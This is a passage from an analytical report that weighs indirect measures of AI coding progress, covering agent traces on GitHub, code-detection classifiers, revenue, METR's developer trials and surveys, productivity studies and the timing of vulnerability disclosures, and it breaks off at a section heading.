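The lag has stayed within a few months partly because Chinese developers could rent advanced chips abroad and learn from American models. Both are becoming harder. Tom's Hardware reports that the United States has tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies, which reportedly led Z.ai to postpone releases, and that Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation. It suggests that the lag could grow to nine months. Raschka's December figure did not show this growth, but chip restrictions would first affect models still in training.

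Developers may also stop publishing their best weights. Alibaba, which has released many open-weight models, already offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service, according to Epoch AI's table. If every Chinese developer had done the same, the best open-weight model on Raschka's index would have been Amazon's Ergo, and the lag on 3 December would have been 177 days instead of 93.

The measurement fails if closed developers don't release their best models. Epoch AI leaves out models without enough public scores and warns that its estimate of the lag may be too short for this reason. If the leading companies released nothing for six months but kept improving their models internally, open-weight developers would catch up with the last public model, and the measured lag would fall towards zero while the real gap might be growing. There would also be no new closed release from which to start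 the next countdown.

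## Usage records: code, downloads and revenue

People use coding tools every day, so records of their use provide evidence of change between model releases. These records can also show that customers find a model useful, whatever its benchmark scores, but every method of counting misses some of the activity.

### Signatures in public code

Programmers save changes to their code as commits and propose a group of commits to a project as a pull request. Much of the world's public code is on GitHub, where anyone can read its commits and pull requests. Coding agents often leave traces there. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, look for three kinds: a line in the commit that names the agent as co-author, a file in the project with instructions for the agent, and a pull request from the agent's own account. These traces rarely mislabel human work, but programmers can switch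 many of them off.

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) put the share of projects using agents at 15% to 19% in mid-October 2025. In February 2026 the same team found that 22% to 29% of 128,018 projects used them, and a rerun in early April gave 26% to 33%. The lower estimate rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month over the winter and about 3 points a month after that. It can hardly fall, because a project that has used an agent usually keeps the trace.

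The upper estimates correct for hidden use. In the April rerun, 15,015 projects had signed commits but no instruction files. Among projects that did have such files, and so certainly used agents, only 65% also had signed commits. If programmers without instruction files sign as often, then

estimated users = projects with signed commits / share of known users who sign = 15,015 / 0.65 ≈ 23,200

so about 8,200 more projects used agents without showing it.

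New projects use coding agents much more than older ones. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, examined 12,794 projects created after August 2025 and found agents in 72% to 76% of them. In the median project that used agents, about 30% of commits carried an agent's signature, compared with 10% in older projects. Selection may explain part of the difference, because a project needed at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code to qualify, and a young project reaches those thresholds sooner with an agent.

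The 30% figure is probably too low. In new projects, the median commit labelled as human added 29 lines, almost three times as many as in older projects. The team finds it implausible that people suddenly started writing so much more, and suspects that agents wrote many of these commits without signing them.

The best-known estimate of Claude Code's share of all public commits is from *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026). It estimated in February that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote 4% of them, and forecast more than 20% by the end of the year. Newer figures count pull requests instead. The research firm Amplifying (2026) sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on about 1 December and found signs of an agent's involvement in 17.8%. GitHub's annual report gives a much higher figure. Agents started 17% of pull requests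 in March and over 40% in September, according to @IT's account of the report, *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026).

| Share | Date | What counts as AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of public commits (O'Laughlin and colleagues) | February 2026 | Commits by Claude Code only |
| 26% to 33% of older projects (Robbes and colleagues) | April 2026 | Any trace of any agent |
| 72% to 76% of new projects (Robbes and colleagues) | April 2026 | Any trace of any agent |
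| Over 40% of pull requests (@IT, from GitHub) | September 2026 | An agent wrote the first draft |
| 17.8% of public pull requests (Amplifying) | December 2026 | A public mark left by an agent |

The last two rows differ in what they count, so the lower figure doesn't mean that agent use fell by half in the autumn. GitHub also counts private repositories, where companies do most of their work, and it can probably recognise agents that leave no public mark. Random error in Amplifying's sample is less than two points either way, which is far too small to explain the difference.

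Total counts are just as easy to misread. In the spring, a GitHub executive said that users were making 275 million commits a week, which DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub'ı vurdu* (2026) reported as about 14-fold growth in a year. That figure relied on an earlier total of about one billion commits, which mainly covered public repositories, as @IT's *「Pythonを抜いた」 いま最も使用されている言語とは GitHubの年次調査「Octoverse 2025」* shows. GitHub's later table, reproduced in Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* (2026), gives 12.9 billion for 2025. A full year at 275 million a week would exceed that total by about 11%.

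Commits did surge later in the year, but the timing is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026) gives 1.4 billion commits for April, 2.9 billion for August and 7.4 billion for September. These figures don't fit GitHub's total of 34.3 billion for the twelve months to September. If no month from October to March was busier than April, then May, June and July must have averaged at least 4.7 billion, well above the August figure. The monthly figures probably don't all count the same thing, so the apparent jump from August to September is poor evidence of a sudden change.

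A few heavy users can also move the totals. Robbes and colleagues found one individual who had created more new projects with agent traces than Microsoft had.

GitHub's merge rates may be better evidence of capability than its volumes. In February, project owners accepted 83% of agent-started pull requests within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the others. By September, the rate for agents had risen to 90%, while the rate for the others was still about 86%. Either better agents or less careful checking by owners could explain the rise.

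### Detecting AI-written code without a signature

A classifier trained to tell AI-written code from human code can also find AI-written code that nobody signed. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) built one for Python functions, the self-contained blocks that make up a program. Their human examples came mostly from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. To create the AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. The classifier was therefore trained on pairs of functions that do the same job and differ mainly in who wrote them.

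A study published in June 2025 estimates that by December 2024, AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions that US programmers contributed to open-source projects on GitHub. The share was 24.3% in Germany and 11.7% in China. The classifier used to detect AI-written code would score an AI-written function higher than a human-written one about 96% of the time. But the study covers only Python, excludes private code, and appeared half a year after its data ended.

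The results of a weaker classifier can be nearly meaningless. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, analysed the thousand most popular GitHub projects and labelled between 25% and 45% of files as AI-written, depending on the language. In tests on equal numbers of human and AI files, their detector caught 72% of the AI files, and 72% of the files it flagged were really AI-written. From these two numbers it follows that it also flagged about 29% of human files. The share it reports is then

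reported share = true share × 0.72 + (1 − true share) × 0.29

The estimated true share for TypeScript is about 38%, compared with a reported 45%. For C, the reported share is 27%, but the estimated true share is below zero because the detector would flag 29% of C files even if people had written all of them.

The time series has the same problem. In two of the four groups of languages, the AI share peaked in the third quarter of 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. False alarms are a more likely cause than early experimentation followed by caution, which is how Wang and colleagues explain the peak. The detector's human examples date from 2008 to 2010, and people's coding style has changed since then.

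### Downloads, tokens and surveys of firms

Package managers, the services from which programmers install software, publish download counts. Amplifying's *Claude Code* lists 22.6 million weekly downloads of Claude Code from npm, the main package manager for JavaScript. This isn't the number of users, because automated systems often download a program again each time they run. Anthropic now recommends installing Claude Code in other ways, so npm downloads could fall while its use grows.

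Some marketplaces sell access to many companies' models and publish how many tokens each model has processed. These counts exclude customers who buy directly from the developer, including most large companies. They also measure the amount of processing more than the results. An agent that works for hours uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question, and DonanımHaber describes a trend called "tokenmaxxing", in which engineers compete to use the most tokens.

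Official surveys avoid most of these problems because they repeatedly ask a representative sample of firms the same question. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share saying yes rose from just under 4% in the autumn of 2023 to just under 10% in the summer of 2025, while the revenue of the leading AI companies grew several-fold each year.

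Both can be true because the survey counts firms, while revenue depends on how much they spend. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), existing customers' spending on Anthropic's products had grown to about nine times its former level by September 2026. A yes-or-no survey would count such a customer as one firm both before and after that growth. The survey also counts a corner shop and a software company equally, so it is a good measure of how widely AI has spread but very slow to show that coding agents have improved.

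### What developers say about their own code

Google has said that AI writes 25% of its new code, then 50% and later 75%. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September. Both companies report these figures themselves, and outsiders can't check them. "New code", "merged code" and "contributions" may measure different things, and a line that a programmer accepts from an autocomplete tool differs from a feature that an agent builds alone. Google's 75% and Anthropic's 80% are therefore not evidence of which company has automated more.

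Shares also become less sensitive as they approach 100%. It helps to convert them into the amount of AI-written code for each unit that people write:

ratio = AI share / (1 − AI share)

When AI writes 25% of code, the ratio of AI-written to human-written code is one third. At 50% it is 1, and at 75% it is 3. Between Anthropic's two figures, 80% and 90%, the ratio more than doubled, from 4 to 9, although it would also rise if people wrote less code.

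Despite their faults, these reports can give an early warning that counts of public commits and downloads can't, because the share can rise as soon as staff start to use an unreleased model. But companies publish the figure only when they choose to.

### The case for revenue

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. A developer can train a model to do well on a test but can't easily persuade thousands of businesses to pay for something useless. By his figures, the combined revenue of the leading companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026.

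The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, uses revenue as one input to its timelines. It found that the leading developer's revenue has grown about 10 times for every 15 ECI points. Turned around, the rule converts revenue into capability:

implied rise in ECI = 15 × log₁₀(new revenue / old revenue)

A doubling of revenue implies 4.5 points. The group says the rule leaves out profit margins and the share of computing power a company uses to serve customers, among other things, and that the relationship may not be exponential.

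The rule fits some companies much better than others. Todd puts OpenAI's revenue growth at threefold to fourfold a year. If its models improved by about 15 ECI points a year, the frontier rate, each tenfold rise in revenue corresponded to a gain of roughly 28 points. Yet OpenAI held the top ECI score from December 2025 to June 2026, even though Anthropic's revenue was growing faster.

### What else moves revenue

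Todd points out that the combined growth rate can rise without any company growing faster. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), and OpenAI's was $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If Anthropic's revenue grows tenfold each year and OpenAI's grows 3.5-fold, their combined revenue grows 5.2-fold in the first year and 6.8-fold in the second, only because Anthropic makes up more of the total. The same composition effect shortens the industry's release interval, and it could account for much of the acceleration in Todd's series.

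A developer's revenue can also grow because customers switch to it from competitors, without any change in what AI can do. The venture firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed US companies and estimated that Anthropic's share of their spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in November 2025 (reported in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, 2026). Over roughly the same two years, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about 100-fold. If the survey is right and consumer spending shifted in the same way, revenue would have grown about 30-fold had Anthropic's share stayed constant.

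Higher prices or lower operating costs can also improve a company's finances. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) reports that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026. At 38%, each dollar spent on running the models brings in $1.61 of revenue, and at 70% it brings in $3.33. Anthropic could therefore have doubled its revenue without spending any more on running its models. Some of the rise in margin may have come from more efficient software, which counts as technical progress, and some from customers' willingness to pay more.

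When chips are scarce, a company can't sell as much as customers want to buy, so its revenue depends partly on when new data centres open. Chip rents may then be a better measure of demand than sales. According to Wiblin, the rent for an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and early July 2026, although such chips normally get cheaper every year. Todd expected the chip shortage to slow Anthropic's growth.

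Until late October 2026, outsiders also had to rely on Anthropic's run rates, which project recent sales over a whole year. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) collected the company's statements, which put the run rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion on 12 February, over $30 billion on 6 April and $47 billion in May. According to a Reuters column that Willison quotes, which relied on an unnamed source, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and monthly subscriptions by 12, so usage-based sales from an unusually busy month are projected over the whole year.

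A fast-growing company's run rate is also much higher than its revenue for the year. Anthropic's run rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 was about twice its revenue for that year. Comparing its 2025 revenue with its run rate in May gives tenfold growth, while comparing the two run rates gives fivefold growth. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) warns that Anthropic and OpenAI may not measure revenue in the same way.

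Anthropic's run rates were consistent with the proper accounts it published for its stock-market listing. Second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, equivalent to $46 billion a year, as one would expect from a run rate that passed $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May.

### The rule tested on Anthropic's accounts

These accounts can be used to test directly whether revenue measures capability, because METR has estimated Anthropic's pace of progress over the same period. The figure below for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the year's total minus the total for the first nine months, which ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa con los resultados* (2026) reports. The growth rates for 2026 come from Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026).

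| Quarter | Revenue, billions of dollars | Growth on the previous quarter | ECI points implied by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 2.0 | 48% | 2.6 |
| January to March 2026 | 4.7 | 132% | 5.5 |
| April to June 2026 | 11.6 | 144% | 5.8 |
| July to September 2026 | 17.0 | 47% | 2.5 |

The usual pace is 15 points a year, or 3.75 points a quarter. METR's estimate of about twice the old pace, measured on Anthropic's own version of the index, is about 6.5 points a quarter. Revenue in the first half of 2026 suggested an acceleration of nearly that size. Revenue in the third quarter suggested a slowdown, just as Anthropic was finishing the unreleased models that helped convince METR the acceleration was real.

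The signal of acceleration disappears when growth is measured over a full year. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12.3 times that of a year earlier, and revenue in 2025 was 11.9 times that of 2024. Both imply 16 points. Growth rates normally fall as companies get bigger, so keeping up the same rate from a base twelve times larger may be a sign of faster progress, but the rule makes no allowance for size.

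Analysts disagree about why Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is nearing saturation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a run of Claude models that people disliked, strong competition from GPT-6 Astra and perhaps seasonal effects, and he expects growth to pick up again. If he is right, the slowdown was partly a sign that OpenAI's models had improved.

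Annualised growth rates exaggerate such swings, because

annualised growth = (growth over the period)^(12 / months in the period)

Todd's figure of 81-fold annual growth for Anthropic in early 2026 means that its run rate tripled in three months. The same calculation gives 4.6-fold annual growth for the third quarter.

### The winter of 2025–26

The clearest jump in the use of coding agents followed Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. Wiblin recounts that in October the well-known programmer Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents "slop". By the end of December, Karpathy was comparing agents' effect on his profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake, and many other programmers were reporting that they could now trust agents with whole projects.

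The usage records show growth at about the same time. Robbes and colleagues found that the number of projects using agents turned sharply upwards in early 2026, among both old and new projects. Claude Code's revenue run rate rose from $1 billion in November to $2.5 billion by February, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* (2026), and Anthropic's total revenue more than doubled from one quarter to the next.

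Benchmarks had given no sign of a sudden change. The top ECI score kept rising at about the pace it had held since September 2024. Wiblin's explanation is that models had become reliable enough to finish long chains of steps. If a task has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, then

probability of finishing the task = pⁿ

A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 36% of 50-step tasks. At 99% it finishes 61%, and at 99.5% it finishes 78%. A programmer who delegates only work that will probably succeed would start delegating these tasks at 99%. Many programmers have a similar threshold, so steady progress can produce a sudden rise in use.

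This makes the revenue jump hard to interpret as a warning. It came well over a year after the acceleration in the public scores, but it was the earliest public sign of the acceleration inside Anthropic, which METR dates to about October 2025. Anthropic's statements of 12 February and 6 April came about four and six months after that acceleration began. Fable 5's score came after eight months and METR's report after thirteen. However, someone who took the revenue jump in April as proof of faster progress could not have ruled out that a steadily improving product had just become good enough to sell.

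Earlier jumps also followed releases, but not every release brought a better model. Daniotti and colleagues found abrupt rises in AI-written code after the launches of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. ChatGPT added a chat window to a model closely related to ones OpenAI was already selling to programmers, so much of the rise after its launch came from easier access. The surge on GitHub around June 2026 is also hard to attribute, because it coincided with the releases of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with agents that could keep working for days, and with services that run those agents in the cloud.

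## Experiments and surveys on what adoption means

Use of coding agents can grow because models have improved, or because more people have discovered existing models. Usage records rarely show which. To find out, researchers have run randomised trials, asked people how much AI helps them, and followed programmers before and after they started using AI. One study relied on a government order that withdrew a model for 19 days.

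### Use, uplift and capability

Use is how many people work with AI tools and how heavily. Uplift is how much more productive the tools make those people, and capability is what the model can do. The total effect on output combines the first two:

extra output = number of users × output per person without AI × (uplift − 1)

In the invented example below, each programmer at a company finishes 10 pieces of work a month without AI.

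| Situation | Users | Uplift | Extra pieces of work per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 1.2 | 400 |
| Twice as many users, same model | 400 | 1.2 | 800 |
| Same users, better model | 200 | 1.4 | 800 |
| Same users and model, more practice | 200 | 1.4 | 800 |

If use doubles and uplift stays the same, the total effect doubles even if the model is no better. Someone who sees only the company's total output can't tell the last three rows apart. Measuring uplift would identify the second row, but it wouldn't distinguish the third from the fourth, because people also get more out of a tool as they learn to use it.

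Use of a coding tool can spread without a better model. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026. An engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent, were about three times as high if more than a quarter of colleagues under the same manager's manager had recently used it than if none had. Some teams may have had work that suited the tool, but if colleagues do persuade each other, use can keep rising for months after a release. Use can also fall for reasons unrelated to the model. Shortly after the study period, Microsoft announced that it would end most engineers' Claude Code licences.

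### METR's randomised trials

A randomised trial assigns by chance who may use AI, or when, so its AI users aren't self-selected. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them faster, and overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

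The 19% figure is out of date, because the models of early 2025 were much weaker than today's. The developers' misjudgement is still relevant, because surveys depend on people's ability to judge how much AI helps them.

METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference to task time.

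The returning developers allow a rough comparison over time:

speed with AI, relative to speed without = 1 / (1 + change in task time)

This gives 0.84 for the first trial and 1.22 for the second, so the effect of AI on speed improved by a factor of about 1.45. If the ten were originally as slow with AI as the whole group, and the two 95% intervals are independent, the factor lies between about 1.05 and 2. Uplift probably rose during 2025, but the trials can't distinguish a slight rise from a doubling.

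METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. The numbers alone don't establish that, and METR also relied on what participants told it.

### Why better tools spoil the trial

METR's main worry was that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. This biases the result in several steps:

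1. Developers who expect AI to help them a great deal decline to take part, because they would have to do about half of their tasks without it.
2. Those who do take part hold back the tasks on which they expect AI to save the most time. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held some back.
3. METR can randomise only the tasks it receives. The comparison is fair for those tasks, but AI helps less with them than with the developers' work as a whole.
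4. Some developers then fail to finish tasks for which METR has forbidden AI. One finished none of them. If these are the slowest tasks, the average time without AI comes out too short.

A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made it easier to refuse. One participant admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

The bias grows as models improve. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time by hand. AI saves 60% of the time on four of them and 5% on the other six, an average of 27%. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%. A better model then saves 60% on seven of the ten tasks, which raises the true average to 43.5%. If the developer now keeps those seven out, the measured saving is still 5%. A series of such trials could show no change while AI was becoming far more useful.

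This example assumes that developers know in advance where AI will help, which the first trial gives some reason to doubt. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found that developers' predictions were somewhat informative. AI sped up work by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. Developers were willing to do all of these tasks without AI, so the gains on the tasks they held back could be much larger.

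METR thinks its result is probably a lower bound for these developers. It also has trouble defining how long a task takes, because people now work on something else while an agent runs, or run several agents at once. None of the remedies it lists solves every problem. If some developers were barred from using AI for the whole trial and the others were allowed it, people would stop holding back individual tasks, but even more of them would refuse to join. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would avoid that selection, but the tasks would no longer be the developers' own work.

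### What users report

A survey avoids this problem because nobody has to give up AI to answer it. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three differently worded questions about the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times the value they would have produced without AI.

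Speed can exceed value because people start doing things that AI has made cheap. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and does the rest of the work at the usual speed:

speed uplift = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

The person has done nearly four weeks' work in one week, but may never have wanted the website enough to build it without AI, so the value of the week's work might hardly have changed.

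METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The medians were 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 for March 2027. If respondents exaggerate by the same proportion for every year, the exaggeration cancels out in the ratios between these medians. Uplift would then have grown 1.5-fold in the past year, and respondents would expect it to grow 1.25-fold in the next. But they gave all three answers at once, and someone impressed by current tools may remember the old ones as worse than they were.

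METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of the gains. Its own staff, who know its finding about overestimation well, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and half of the sample regularly used Claude Code, so the respondents probably like AI more than most technical workers do.

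Still, a survey is easy to repeat. If METR asks the same people again in March 2027, it can use their answers for that month to test both the forecast of 2.5 and their memory of 2026. METR recommends that companies wanting to track how much AI speeds up their research ask managers, who may judge the gains more accurately than the people doing the work.

### Twice as many pull requests

Two large studies measured output instead of asking about it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. The records include 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

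The company's average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The company's total rose 3.1-fold because the number of active developers also grew about 1.5-fold. An outsider who saw only the total would have overestimated the change per person.

To estimate how much of the rise was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with colleagues' output in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. Their main estimate is that output in April 2026 was 1.46 times what it would have been without AI. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who have not yet adopted, give average increases of roughly 14% to 18%, one of which is not statistically significant. These methods may understate an effect that grows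 with time, but their lower estimates show that the size of the effect is uncertain.

The extra pull requests don't seem to come from splitting work into smaller pieces, since their median size grew from 35 to 61 lines. But the number of developers who reviewed code grew much more slowly than the amount of code, and the share of pull requests that another person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

This company's data also show how misleading token counts can be. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold.

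### More code than software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people were using such tools undetected. They did so for three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

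| Kind of output | Output relative to the level before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, although three of the marketplaces had clearly more new apps.

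Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by human bottlenecks. People still have to review code, combine it and decide what to release. Their model has a parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI's output can replace human effort. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If AI does a share s of the work at one stage at no cost, and human effort stays the same, output at that stage can rise at most by a factor of

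(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

With σ = 0.25, the exponent is one third. AI that did half of the work at no cost would raise output by at most 26%, and even AI that did 90% would only slightly more than double it. The number of releases is therefore a poor warning signal, because models could become much more capable before that number changed much.

### Practice or better models

The two studies disagree about why the gains grew over time. He and colleagues attribute most of the growth to accumulated use, although they treat this as an association and could not measure the effect of new models. When they tried, they estimated an effect of −19% for Opus 4.5 and +85% for Opus 4.6. The same method gave −21% for a fictitious release in August 2025, when no model came out, so it was evidently detecting other changes at the company.

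Demirer and colleagues think better models were the main cause. They followed people who had adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. Their extra commits fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the leading Claude models, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Programmers who had adopted GitHub's autocomplete tool in 2022 showed no such rise, and the model behind that tool did not change during the months studied.

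This is better evidence about capability, because practice would normally produce a gradual rise, and following the same people excludes new users. But it depends on a single jump, which came when many programmers were changing their minds about agents. The paper appeared in May 2026, six months after Opus 4.5 was released.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The export controls on Claude Fable 5 created an unusual experiment because users had no choice about losing the model. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) tracked 297 of these users before, during and after the suspension, which lasted from 12 June to 1 July 2026. Most switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. The control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

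The share of pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 (interval from −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also examined five ordinary model upgrades and found no increase in that share after any of them.

The paper's title claims more than these results support. In the week before an upgrade, developers already had 94.5% of their pull requests merged, so no model could have raised the share by more than 5.5 points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who opened the request also merged it in 95% of cases. The number of merged pull requests per week, which has no such ceiling, rose by 2.4% after upgrades, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%, so the data are consistent with a real gain of 10%. Developers may also have given the stronger model harder tasks.

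Use of Fable 5 was no better a guide to its ability. In its first three days, 82% of these developers' pull requests named it. After access returned, only 27% did, although Fable 5 still scored higher than Opus 4.8.

### Which measures come closest to capability

Use per person is the weakest of the candidate measures. It changes with price, company policy, colleagues and habit, and token use in particular can grow greatly with little effect on output.

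The share of work that people accept without correction should be a closer measure of capability, since it depends on the work's quality, but only if somebody checks the work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) finds no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects, although people may have looked at some without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers, and finds that human review generally declines as signs of AI automation increase. This finding makes it more likely that less careful checking contributed to the rise in GitHub's merge rate for agents during 2026.

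Of the measures of adoption, the length of the tasks people delegate comes closest to tracking AI capability, if length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. Lines of code would be a useless measure of length because agents write so many more of them than people do. Longer tasks require a more reliable model, and people who repeatedly get bad results will go back to delegating shorter ones. But delegated tasks can also get longer because people have become more trusting or less careful.

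Task length and acceptance rate are therefore most informative together. If a team's agents once succeeded at 90% of one-hour tasks and now succeed at 90% of four-hour tasks, the acceptance rate alone doesn't show the improvement. The useful figure is the longest task length at which a fixed share of the work passes a proper check without correction. METR's time horizon measures something similar on test tasks. Public pull requests don't record how long a person would have needed. Companies can measure the figure on their own work, as OpenAI did in the data that Naam used to question METR's chart.

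## Vulnerability disclosures and security advisories

Counts of published software vulnerabilities may rise before a model's public release if selected partners use the model to search their own software and publish the flaws they repair. Outsiders can't get such early warning from release dates or most adoption figures. But most flaws become public weeks or months after somebody finds them, and the counts also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

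### From discovery to public record

A vulnerability usually becomes public in six steps:

1. A person or an AI agent finds a possible flaw.
2. Somebody confirms that it is real, usually by triggering it.
3. The finder reports it privately to the people who maintain the software.
4. The maintainers judge how serious it is, then write and test a repair.
5. They release the repair, often with a security advisory, a notice that tells users which versions have the flaw and what to install.
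6. An authorised organisation, often the software's vendor, publishes a CVE record.

Finders first keep a flaw private so that attackers don't learn about it before a repair exists. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a November review of AI in vulnerability research that has not yet been peer reviewed, gives 90 days as the common deadline. After that, the finder may publish the details. Analysts count CVEs by publication date, which can be months after discovery.

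A flaw that Anthropic's staff found and reported on 24 February 2026, their first day with Claude Mythos Preview, might appear only on 25 May if the maintainers used the whole 90 days. Lbath and colleagues' figures show how much the delay varies:

| Route | Days from report to fix | Date of fix, if reported on 24 February |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to Google's Chrome that name an AI finder, 2026 | 16 to 26 | 12 to 22 March |
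| Outside reports to Chrome, 2026 | 36 to 45 | 1 to 10 April |
| Common deadline | 90 | 25 May |
| Zero Day Initiative, yearly medians, 2016 to 2026 | 96 to 119 | 31 May to 23 June |
| Zero Day Initiative, latest quarter | 148 | 22 July |

The Zero Day Initiative passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives them 120 days to fix the flaws. Its latest figure is based on only 28 cases. Its medians exclude unfixed flaws, so the typical delay is longer than the medians.

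A vendor that finds flaws in its own code has no outside deadline and can release many fixes at once. Microsoft publishes most of its fixes on one day each month, so a large batch may cover flaws found over several months.

### How the delay reshapes a surge

The number of flaws published in a month is the sum, over every possible delay, of

flaws found that long ago × share of flaws published after that delay

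Suppose researchers find 100 flaws a month until February and 300 a month from March. Half of all flaws become public after one month and the other half after three. The published count is then 100 in March, 200 in April and May, and 300 in June. An outsider would see two increases and might attribute the second to a model released in May, although the rate of discovery rose only once, in March.

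When the delay between discovery and publication shortens, the count rises even if the rate of discovery doesn't change. If the delay falls steadily from 90 days to 30 over four months, those four months of records contain six months of discoveries, which looks like a 50% rise. Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time from report to fix, so a shorter delay probably explains little of the rise in 2026.

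Disclosure delays may soon get shorter, because keeping a flaw private for a long time makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find it. By one older estimate, other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. But in October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites, within six weeks. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any flaw found with a language model as already public.

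### Epoch's count of severe flaws

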